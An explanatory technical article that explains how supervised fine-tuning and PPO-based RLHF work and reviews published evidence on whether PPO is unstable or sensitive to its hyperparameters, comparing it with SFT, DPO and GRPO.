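# Instability and hyperparameter sensitivity of PPO-based RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

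## What do supervised fine-tuning and PPO-based RLHF do?

Developers pretrain a large language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further, on much less data, toward the behaviour they want. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, often written by people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains it to produce answers that score highly under a second model, which developers have fitted to human judgments about which of two answers is better. The classic algorithm for RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and first tried on simulated robots and Atari games.

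PPO-based RLHF has a reputation for being harder to get right than SFT. Practitioners describe runs that fail outright and results that change with the learning rate or other hyperparameters, which are settings a person chooses before training. Judging that reputation requires knowing what each method computes and how many hyperparameters it has.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The data for SFT are pairs of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, where the answer is a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to each possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Reinforcement learning has a name for a rule of this kind, a policy, and the RLHF literature uses it for the language model in training. SFT minimises the loss

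$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. Pretraining uses the same loss. The difference is that SFT code usually skips the prompt tokens, so that the model learns to write responses and not queries; Manning, the publisher of a textbook on RLHF, lists this masking among the standard details, along with smaller batches than in pretraining.

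In each training step, the code draws a batch of pairs, say 128, and runs each through the model once. A single pass gives the model's predictions at every position of the answer, because the true earlier tokens are already available to condition on. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Backpropagation then computes how the average loss would change with each weight, and an optimizer, usually a version of Adam, moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets that distance, and a schedule typically shrinks the rate during the run. One full pass through the data is an epoch.

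Supervised fine-tuning runs can be short. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 116,722 human-written summaries of Reddit posts for one epoch in batches of 128, or about 900 updates. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) used a million instruction samples for two epochs in batches of 1,024, or just under 2,000 updates. In both cases, the dataset set the target token for every position before training began, and nothing the model did during training could change it.

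### The reward model

OpenAI developed the standard form of RLHF for general-purpose assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied a three-step procedure to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. Earlier work had used the procedure for summarization and for continuing text in a given style.

The first step is SFT, in their case on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs, and RLHF then starts from the resulting model. When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO on a model that had not gone through SFT, its ability to produce language deteriorated severely.

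In the second step, people compare answers and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for 33,000 prompts. The reward model itself is a language model, usually a copy of the SFT model, with its last layer swapped out: where that layer used to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the new one produces a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a pair in which a labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

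$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the labeler prefers the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. This step is again ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs.

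The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero before the third step.

### The objective and the four models

The third step trains the policy against the reward model, on prompts that need no human labels at all (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). The quantity to maximise is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

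$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average of the log-ratio over answers from the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of log-ratio. If the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce some answer, the log-ratio is 10, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the answer loses half a point of reward. The penalty's effect depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the spread of the reward scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$.

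According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in pretraining updates, weighted by a separate coefficient, because the policy's performance on public language benchmarks had dropped.

The important difference from SFT sits in the subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$. The answers come from the model in training, so there is no list of correct tokens to compare them with, only a score for what the model happened to write. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, deal with this by making each sampled token more or less likely according to how well things turned out:

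$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

In this notation, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of how much better that token did than expected. If we set $\hat{A}_t = 1$ everywhere and replace the sampled tokens with tokens from human answers, the expression becomes the SFT gradient, apart from the sign. RLHF has to estimate the weights $\hat{A}_t$ from samples, which adds noise.

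"Better than expected" requires an expectation, and PPO trains another model to supply it. That brings the number of models in memory to four:

- The policy writes the answers. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and PPO trains it.
- The value model, or critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO trains it alongside the policy. It commonly starts as a copy of the reward model.
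- The reward model scores finished answers. Its training ended in the second step, and it stays frozen.
- The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. It is frozen too.

SFT needs only the model being trained. Huang and colleagues trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on machines with eight H100 processors. For the largest models, they moved the reference and reward models to ordinary computer memory during PPO. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now popular for training models to reason, drops the value model and uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as the expected reward.

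### One PPO iteration

PPO alternates between generating answers and training the model on them. Unless another source is named, the figures below come from Huang and colleagues' summarization runs.

**Sampling.** The policy generates one answer of at most 53 tokens for each prompt in a batch of 512. It samples each token from its own probabilities, which a temperature of 0.7 shifts somewhat toward the likelier tokens. The code stores the log-probability of every sampled token. These stored values represent the "old" policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy as it was when it generated the batch, so PPO does not need a fifth model.

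The reward model takes each prompt with its answer and outputs one score at the end-of-text token. An answer without this token receives a fixed score of −1, because the reward model has learned to give meaningful scores only at that token.

**Charging for drift.** The code compares the policy's log-probabilities with those of the reference model, token by token, and builds a reward for each position:

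$$R_t = -\beta\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big] + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In one logged example, the reward model's score of 4.50 is applied at the last token, and all the other tokens receive only small KL penalties. A penalty can be negative, which raises the reward, when the policy assigns a token a lower probability than the reference model does.

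**Estimating advantages.** A whole answer has earned one substantial number, and the algorithm must now spread credit for it over dozens of tokens. The value model gives a prediction $V(s_t)$ of the reward to come at each position. Comparing consecutive predictions yields an error term

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when matters look better after token $t$ than they did before it. After the last token there is no further reward, so $V(s_{T+1})=0$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots, adds up these terms with decreasing weight:

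$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The index $l$ counts tokens ahead of position $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The parameter $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. When $\lambda = 0$, the only later prediction used is the one for the next token. The intermediate predictions cancel out at $\lambda = 1$, leaving the discounted sum of actual rewards minus the prediction at token $t$.

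The choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether PPO makes a token more or less likely. Suppose a three-token answer gets a final score of 2.0, and the value model predicts 1.0, 1.5 and 1.2 before the first, second and third tokens. With $\gamma = 1$ and KL penalties ignored, the error terms are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. These are the advantages when $\lambda = 0$, so PPO makes the second token less likely. When $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, so PPO makes that token more likely. At the usual $\lambda = 0.95$, they are about 0.94, 0.46 and 0.8.

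Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain that a high $\lambda$ gives estimates that are right on average but vary a great deal, while a low $\lambda$ gives steadier estimates that are skewed by any error in the value model. A $\gamma$ below 1 distorts the gradient even when the value model is perfect. There is little reason to accept that distortion for language models. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score applies to the answer as a whole, and that nearly all RLHF implementations set $\gamma$ to 1. Many implementations then standardise the advantages across the batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

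**Updating.** Writing the answers was expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch. From the second step on, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the gap with a ratio for each token,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and maximises the clipped objective that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced:

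$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\Big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}\big(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\Big)\right].$$

The average runs over all sampled tokens, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that interval. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If its advantage is negative, the objective rewards lowering the probability down to 0.08. When a probability has moved the wrong way, such as falling despite a positive advantage, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the full gradient pushes it back. Clipping only removes the incentive to move a probability past the limit, and updates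 meant for other tokens can still carry it further.

The usual value of $\varepsilon$, 0.2, comes from tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues rated each variant of the algorithm on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit on the updates.

The value model learns from the same batch. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and a target, usually the advantage estimate plus the prediction it made at sampling time:

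$$L^{\text{VF}}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\big(V_\psi(s_t)-\hat{R}_t\big)^2\right],\qquad \hat{R}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t).$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the value model's weights. The code multiplies this loss by a coefficient $c_1$ and adds it to the policy's loss, so the total to minimise is $-L^{\text{CLIP}} + c_1 L^{\text{VF}}$. Some versions also include a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

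After four updates, the code discards the batch, makes the current policy the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and repeats the process with the next 512 prompts. This training is called on-policy because the samples always come from the current policy or one a few updates old. The summarization runs continued for a million answers, or about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates.

Clipping thus keeps the policy near one earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is updated with every batch, while the KL penalty keeps it near another, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take a single gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio is exactly 1 when the step is computed and clipping has no effect.

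### The settings

SFT involves four main choices. PPO involves counterparts of those four and about ten more, and published recipes differ on several of them. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) also set $\beta$ to 0.05, but lowered it to 0.0325 with larger reward models. Zheng and colleagues cite a value of 0.001 from Anthropic's early work. Zheng's team also gave the value model a separate learning rate of 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, more than three times the policy's 5 × 10⁻⁷. The importance of the value-loss weight depends on the set-up. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues considered it irrelevant in their robotics runs, where the policy and value model shared no parameters.

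Newer methods have fewer hyperparameters, but they still need tuning. GRPO, for example, has no value model and so doesn't need $\lambda$ or $c_1$. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from a standard GRPO recipe and still search over six settings, including learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ and clip ranges from 0.05 to 0.3.

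The values in the table come from Huang and colleagues, who used the same learning rate throughout to make their results easier to reproduce.

| Setting | What it controls | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each change to the policy's weights | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Schedule | How the learning rate changes during the run | Cosine | Linear |
| Batch size | Number of examples, or of sampled answers, behind each update | 128 | 512 |
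| Epochs | Passes through the examples, or through the prompts | 1 | About 8.6 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Price of drifting from the reference model | – | 0.05 |
| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | How far a token's probability can move before the incentive to move it further vanishes | – | 0.2 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | Weight of later rewards compared with earlier ones | – | 1 |
| GAE parameter $\lambda$ | Reliance on actual rewards as against the value model's predictions | – | 0.95 |
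| Value-model learning rate | Size of each change to the value model's weights | – | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Value-loss weight $c_1$ | Share of the value model's error in the total loss | – | 0.1 |
| Updates per batch | Gradient steps on one batch of answers before sampling anew | – | 4 |
| Sampling temperature | Randomness of the answers the policy learns from | – | 0.7 |
| Answer length | Maximum number of tokens the policy may write | – | 53 |
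| Reward scaling | Shifting, rescaling or capping of scores before they reach PPO | – | Human summaries average zero; further rescaling optional |

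## What exactly is claimed, and where does the claim come from?

Researchers who call PPO unstable may mean that single runs collapse, that results depend strongly on the settings, or that identical settings give different results from run to run. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, so each needs its own measurement.

### Three meanings of "unstable"

A run collapses when its reward or output quality drops suddenly and does not recover. Counting collapses requires a rule that separates them from ordinary fluctuation. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) mark a collapse at the first step where performance falls more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stays there for 100 steps. They repeat the run with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random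 choices, and report the share of runs that collapse in the first half of training.

Hyperparameter sensitivity is how much a method's final score changes when its settings change. Researchers measure it by varying one setting, such as the learning rate, or by trying a grid of combinations and looking at the spread of scores. The result depends on the range they search, because almost any method fails if the learning rate is a thousand times too high. A fair comparison of PPO with SFT needs ranges of similar width around each method's best value.

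Researchers measure seed variance by changing only the seed between runs, but a handful of runs can mislead them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half the time, comparisons based on five runs per Atari game showed a difference where none existed. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging. This gives a steadier estimate of typical performance, but it can hide collapse, because the average leaves out every failed run if fewer than a quarter of the runs fail.

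The number of runs a team needs to reach a good result doesn't depend only on how sensitive or stable the method is. A sensitive method can need few runs if the same values work for every model and dataset, and a method that never collapses can need many because it has many settings. Testing every combination of three values per setting takes 81 runs for the four main choices in SFT and about 4.8 million for the fourteen PPO settings listed earlier. No team runs a grid that large, so people start from published values and adjust a few.

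### Evidence from simulated robots

PPO had a reputation for instability and sensitivity to hyperparameters before it was used on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested PPO and three other algorithms on simulated bodies that learn to move, including a one-legged Hopper and a running HalfCheetah. They generally changed one setting at a time and ran each version with five random seeds.

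PPO failed most clearly with a larger policy network. It averaged 2,790 points on Hopper with two hidden layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The standard errors were 62 and 33, so performance depended strongly on network size and varied little between seeds. The larger network's updates moved the policy about 34 times as far, as measured by KL divergence, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that it may need a different learning rate or clip range. Enlarging the value network instead made little difference on Hopper.

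Henderson and colleagues' best-known test of random seeds used PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. A comparison of two algorithms with five seeds each could therefore show a convincing gap even if neither was better. PPO's variation across seeds depended on the task, with a 95% confidence interval for its average return of 2,589 to 2,847 on Hopper and 1,920 to 4,165 on HalfCheetah. Henderson and colleagues judged TRPO and PPO the most stable of the four algorithms they tested.

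Scores also depended on the code. Three public implementations of TRPO, run with the same settings, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) looks for the causes of differences like these. It lists nine features of OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original PPO paper left out or barely described, such as rescaling the rewards and shrinking the learning rate during training.

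They tested four of these features in all 16 combinations on two tasks, with five seeds and a range of learning rates for each. Reward scaling, the shrinking learning rate and the way the code initialised the networks each had a large effect. They then ran PPO and TRPO with and without the extra features, and trained at least 80 agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Extra features | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
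|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the extra features raised PPO's score by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching algorithms changed the score by less than 5%. The algorithm mattered more on Humanoid, where TRPO with these features clearly beat PPO.

Engstrom and colleagues also suggest why PPO is sensitive to the learning rate. Clipping does not affect the first gradient step on each batch, so the size of that step depends on the optimizer and the steepness of the objective. Even in well-tuned runs, the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the clip limit. They did not separately test whether this explains the sensitivity.

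"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" says in its introduction that deep reinforcement learning methods "still are not nearly as reliable as their (deep) supervised learning counterparts". It cites earlier work as support, including "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" by Henderson et al. Neither paper includes a supervised model trained for comparison or reports how often PPO runs collapsed.

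In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested collapse more directly by training PPO and two other algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, on HalfCheetah. When training was 30% complete, they multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps and then restored it. All three algorithms had performed similarly before the spike, but PPO's performance then collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 kept learning.

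One possible explanation is that SAC and TD3 store up to a million past steps and keep training on them, so most of their data still comes from a working policy. PPO trains only on what the damaged policy collects next. Zhang and colleagues present the result as learning curves and do not say how many seeds collapsed, so the experiment shows that PPO can fail in this way but not how often. It also tests recovery from a brief shock, not sensitivity to a learning rate that stays fixed throughout. Their language-model experiments trained GPT-2 to predict the next token and did not use PPO.

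### Evidence from machine translation

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) studied a setting closer to RLHF, but did not use PPO. It mainly tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a model already trained to translate German into English, with no clipping and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward came from BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one.

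Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. Repeating the experiment with a reward of 1 for every token, which carries no information about quality, gave a score of 30.72. The proposed explanation is that REINFORCE mostly samples tokens that are already likely and, when rewards are positive, makes them even more likely. Probability therefore concentrates on the model's top choices, and this alone may improve the translations.

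*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes how much this explains. In experiments that deliberately raised or lowered this concentration of probability, BLEU gains did not depend on it. One variant, with rescaled rewards, improved BLEU without concentrating probability any further. The constant-reward result also doesn't carry over directly to PPO, which subtracts the value model's prediction from the reward. If every answer earned the same reward and the value model predicted it correctly, the advantages would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from. Similarly, the model stopped learning when Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant to make the average reward zero.

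They did find that learning was slow. In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, REINFORCE made the correct token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most likely. When the real translation model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

This is evidence of sample inefficiency (needing many samples to learn), not instability. Choshen and colleagues describe their BLEU improvement as "very stable across metrics, trials and pretrained models". The closest they come to reporting fragility is a remark that, with a learning rate ten times higher, their stopping rule ended the run without keeping any update.

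### How the claim reached RLHF

Papers on RLHF cite the paper by Choshen's team as proof that PPO is unstable, although the team tested neither PPO nor alignment. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) cite it when they call PPO "unstable and sample-inefficient in aligning LLMs", and again in an appendix when they call PPO "significantly less stable as compared to supervised learning". In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) write that PPO training is "known to be unstable and sample-inefficient", again citing only Choshen's paper. The two RLHF papers share an author, Wei Xiong, which may explain the similar wording.

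*Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead cites Engstrom's team for the claims that PPO-style algorithms are unstable, are sample-inefficient and need careful tuning. The team's robot experiments support the claim about tuning. The experiments did not measure sample efficiency, which Engstrom and colleagues mention only as something PPO's designers had hoped to improve.

The step from these experiments to RLHF leaves out several differences:

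- **Starting point.** The simulated robots learned from scratch, with small networks, whereas PPO in RLHF starts from the SFT model. One of the influential features in the robot code, the way it initialised the policy network, has no direct counterpart when the policy starts from pretrained weights.
- **KL penalty.** Neither the robot nor the translation experiments had one.
- **Reward.** The robots received a reward at every time step, and Choshen's team estimated one for each token by sampling ways to finish the translation. RLHF has only the reward model's single score per answer, and Zhong and colleagues argue that such sparse rewards make learning harder.

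Starting from a pretrained model and using a KL penalty could make PPO more stable on language models than on robots, but giving only one reward per answer could make it less stable. The older experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Lin and colleagues had better evidence from their own runs on a 3-billion-parameter language model. In failed runs, the model suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences, and the reward dropped. Batch sizes of 128 and 2,048 made training unstable, so they settled on 512. Lowering the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.05 increased the final reward, but below 0.05 the model collapsed before reaching its best score. They saw this pattern across more than 20 runs.

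These runs show that RLHF itself can collapse and is sensitive to its settings, and they give some idea of how much tuning it needs. Lin and colleagues searched over PPO's learning rate, $\beta$, batch size and number of passes over each batch. For an alternative that applies ordinary fine-tuning to the model's own best-scoring answers, they mainly compared three learning rates. They don't report what share of the PPO runs collapsed. They ran the final PPO settings with three seeds and kept the best model. Henderson's team had warned against this practice, which hides the variation between seeds. Other groups have since varied PPO's settings on language models more systematically.

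### What developers have said

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) helped spread the claim. It introduced DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as a replacement for the usual RLHF pipeline. The abstract calls RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and presents DPO as stable and as needing no significant hyperparameter tuning. The criticism covers the whole procedure, including the reward model, not just PPO. It does not specify whether "unstable" means collapse, sensitivity or seed variance. Later surveys repeat the claim in similar terms. For example, *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes RLHF as complex and prone to instability before introducing DPO as the more stable alternative.

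Meta's developers first trained *Llama 2* (2023) with rejection sampling, which generates several answers and fine-tunes the model on the best one, and later added PPO. For the next generation, they chose DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they also explored PPO, but that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following instructions. Its introduction gives a more general reason, that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

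Stability is separate from compute and final performance, since a method can be repeatable and still need too much compute. DPO also needed some stabilising, so the Llama 3 team excluded certain formatting tokens from its loss.

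## How much do PPO results vary across settings and random seeds?

Several groups have trained language models with PPO under many settings and published the failures along with the successes. Most ran these experiments for another purpose, such as testing a theory or promoting a rival method, and most of their models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. In these experiments, PPO's results varied much more between settings than between random seeds, although the seed tests mostly used settings that already worked.

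### How often runs fail

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) counted how many runs failed as they varied the settings, comparing PPO with their own method of the same name. SuperHF generates 16 answers to a prompt and fine-tunes the model, with a KL penalty, on the one that the reward model scores highest. They used both methods to train LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

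In a count of 100 runs from several sweeps, 37% of the PPO runs diverged, meaning that the loss exploded, and only 15.0% raised the reward during training. At least 48% of the PPO runs therefore neither diverged nor raised the reward, and counting only the diverged runs would miss this larger group. With SuperHF, 85.4% of runs raised the reward and none diverged in this way.

These percentages depend on which settings the team tried. A sweep with more high learning rates would produce more divergence, and the paper doesn't report which values were swept or how the 100 runs were split between the two methods. If the split was roughly even, each percentage is based on about 50 runs.

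Mukobi's team also found that an early version of TRL, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, worked poorly on LLaMA and their prompts without changes. Getting PPO to perform acceptably took "many months and hundreds of training runs". They started from the settings of StackLLaMA, an earlier open-source project that had trained a LLaMA model with PPO, and ended up with a quarter of its learning rate and an eighth of its batch size. Rescaling the rewards helped, but several other changes, such as shifting the average reward to zero, made no noticeable difference.

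SuperHF, by contrast, performed well from the first implementation. The team had designed it to replace PPO and so had an interest in this result, but they spent months on PPO, which makes it unlikely that they neglected the baseline. However, a SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run.

In Lin and colleagues' collapsed runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, described earlier, the value model's loss rose sharply either before the policy collapsed or at the same time. They tried a higher learning rate for the value model, a lower one, and one that changed every ten batches, but saw no significant improvement in stability or reward.

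Restarting worked better. They saved the models at every iteration and, after a collapse, returned to the policy from three iterations earlier. They then trained a fresh value model alone for one iteration before resuming normal training. The restarted runs still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations, but they reached a much higher reward first.

The value model may have caused these collapses, but its loss would also have risen if the policy had broken first, because the drop in rewards would have made the value model's predictions wrong. The restart doesn't identify the cause either, because it both replaced the value model and restored an earlier policy.

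The right settings also depended on how much of the model Lin's team trained. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and two passes over each batch when training all the weights, but 10⁻⁵ and four passes with LoRA. They note that LoRA could reach a higher reward because the models trained on all their weights collapsed before reaching their best performance.

Tuning the alternatives took less work. For rejection sampling, the team mainly tuned the learning rate and took most other settings from an earlier paper by several of the same authors. For DPO, they tried three values of β and three learning rates. The difference in effort partly reflects how much the team already knew about each method. Lin's team also used TRL for PPO, so weaknesses in that library could have contributed to the failures in both studies.

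### How much the final score depends on the settings

The most detailed figures come from *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), which calculates the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence from the starting model. The paper then compares models trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO against that limit, using a sweep meant to give each method a fair chance.

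They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr to respond safely to BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They scored each run by its largest gain in average reward over the starting model, within a fixed range of KL divergence. The medians and percentages below are based on their run-by-run results.

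| Task (theoretical limit) | Method | Runs | Lowest gain | Median gain | Highest gain | Lowest as share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (2.764) | PPO | 13 | 0.918 | 1.698 | 2.084 | 44% |
| | GRPO | 13 | 1.886 | 2.066 | 2.117 | 89% |
| | DPO | 18 | 0.512 | 1.361 | 1.690 | 30% |
| TL;DR (0.387) | PPO | 15 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 5% |
| | GRPO | 15 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.282 | 62% |
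| | DPO | 18 | 0.044 | 0.194 | 0.218 | 20% |

On BeaverTails, the best PPO run came within 2% of the best GRPO run, but the median PPO run was 18% below the median GRPO run. A team with only one attempt would therefore have had good reason to prefer GRPO, though the choice would have mattered little to a team that could run the whole sweep. On TL;DR, even the best PPO run was behind GRPO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two highest PPO runs on that task out of their main comparison because they considered them too noisy. The best gain among the remaining PPO runs was 0.187.

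DPO was also sensitive to hyperparameters, mostly the learning rate, although its inventors had presented it as needing no significant tuning. On BeaverTails, with β at 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the gain fell from 1.690 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ to 0.516 at 10⁻⁶. On TL;DR, by contrast, all six runs at 10⁻⁷ gained 0.105 or less, while all twelve runs at higher rates gained at least 0.165.

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because each method had its own grid:

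| Task | Method | Learning rates | Values of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | PPO | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| | GRPO | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 to 0.02 |
| | DPO | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| TL;DR | PPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 to 0.02 |
| | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| | DPO | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 to 0.1 |

On BeaverTails, the sweeps varied β by a factor of 50 for PPO and about 7 for GRPO, so GRPO may look steadier there partly because its search was narrower. On TL;DR, GRPO's β varied by a factor of 10,000, and even the smallest value gave 62% of the best gain, but its learning rate varied only twofold, compared with twentyfold for PPO. The sweeps also varied settings that only one or two of the methods have, such as PPO's number of passes over each batch and GRPO's number of answers per prompt.

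Individual settings in the PPO sweep had inconsistent effects. With β at 0.05, a sampling temperature of 1.0 and one pass over each batch, tripling the learning rate on BeaverTails cut the gain from 1.908 to 0.918, but with β at 0.01, a temperature of 0.7 and two passes, the same change raised it from 1.544 to 1.810. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 reduced the gain from 1.908 to 1.232, but lowering it to 0.001 gave 1.573.

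Either the settings interact strongly or the results vary a lot by chance, and one run per combination isn't enough to tell which. Some rows of the sweep list identical settings, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the noise. Two such GRPO runs on BeaverTails gained 2.104 and 1.909, a gap that covers most of GRPO's range on that task, though the runs may have differed in a setting that the table leaves out. Two PPO runs with matching settings on TL;DR were much closer, at 0.147 and 0.157.

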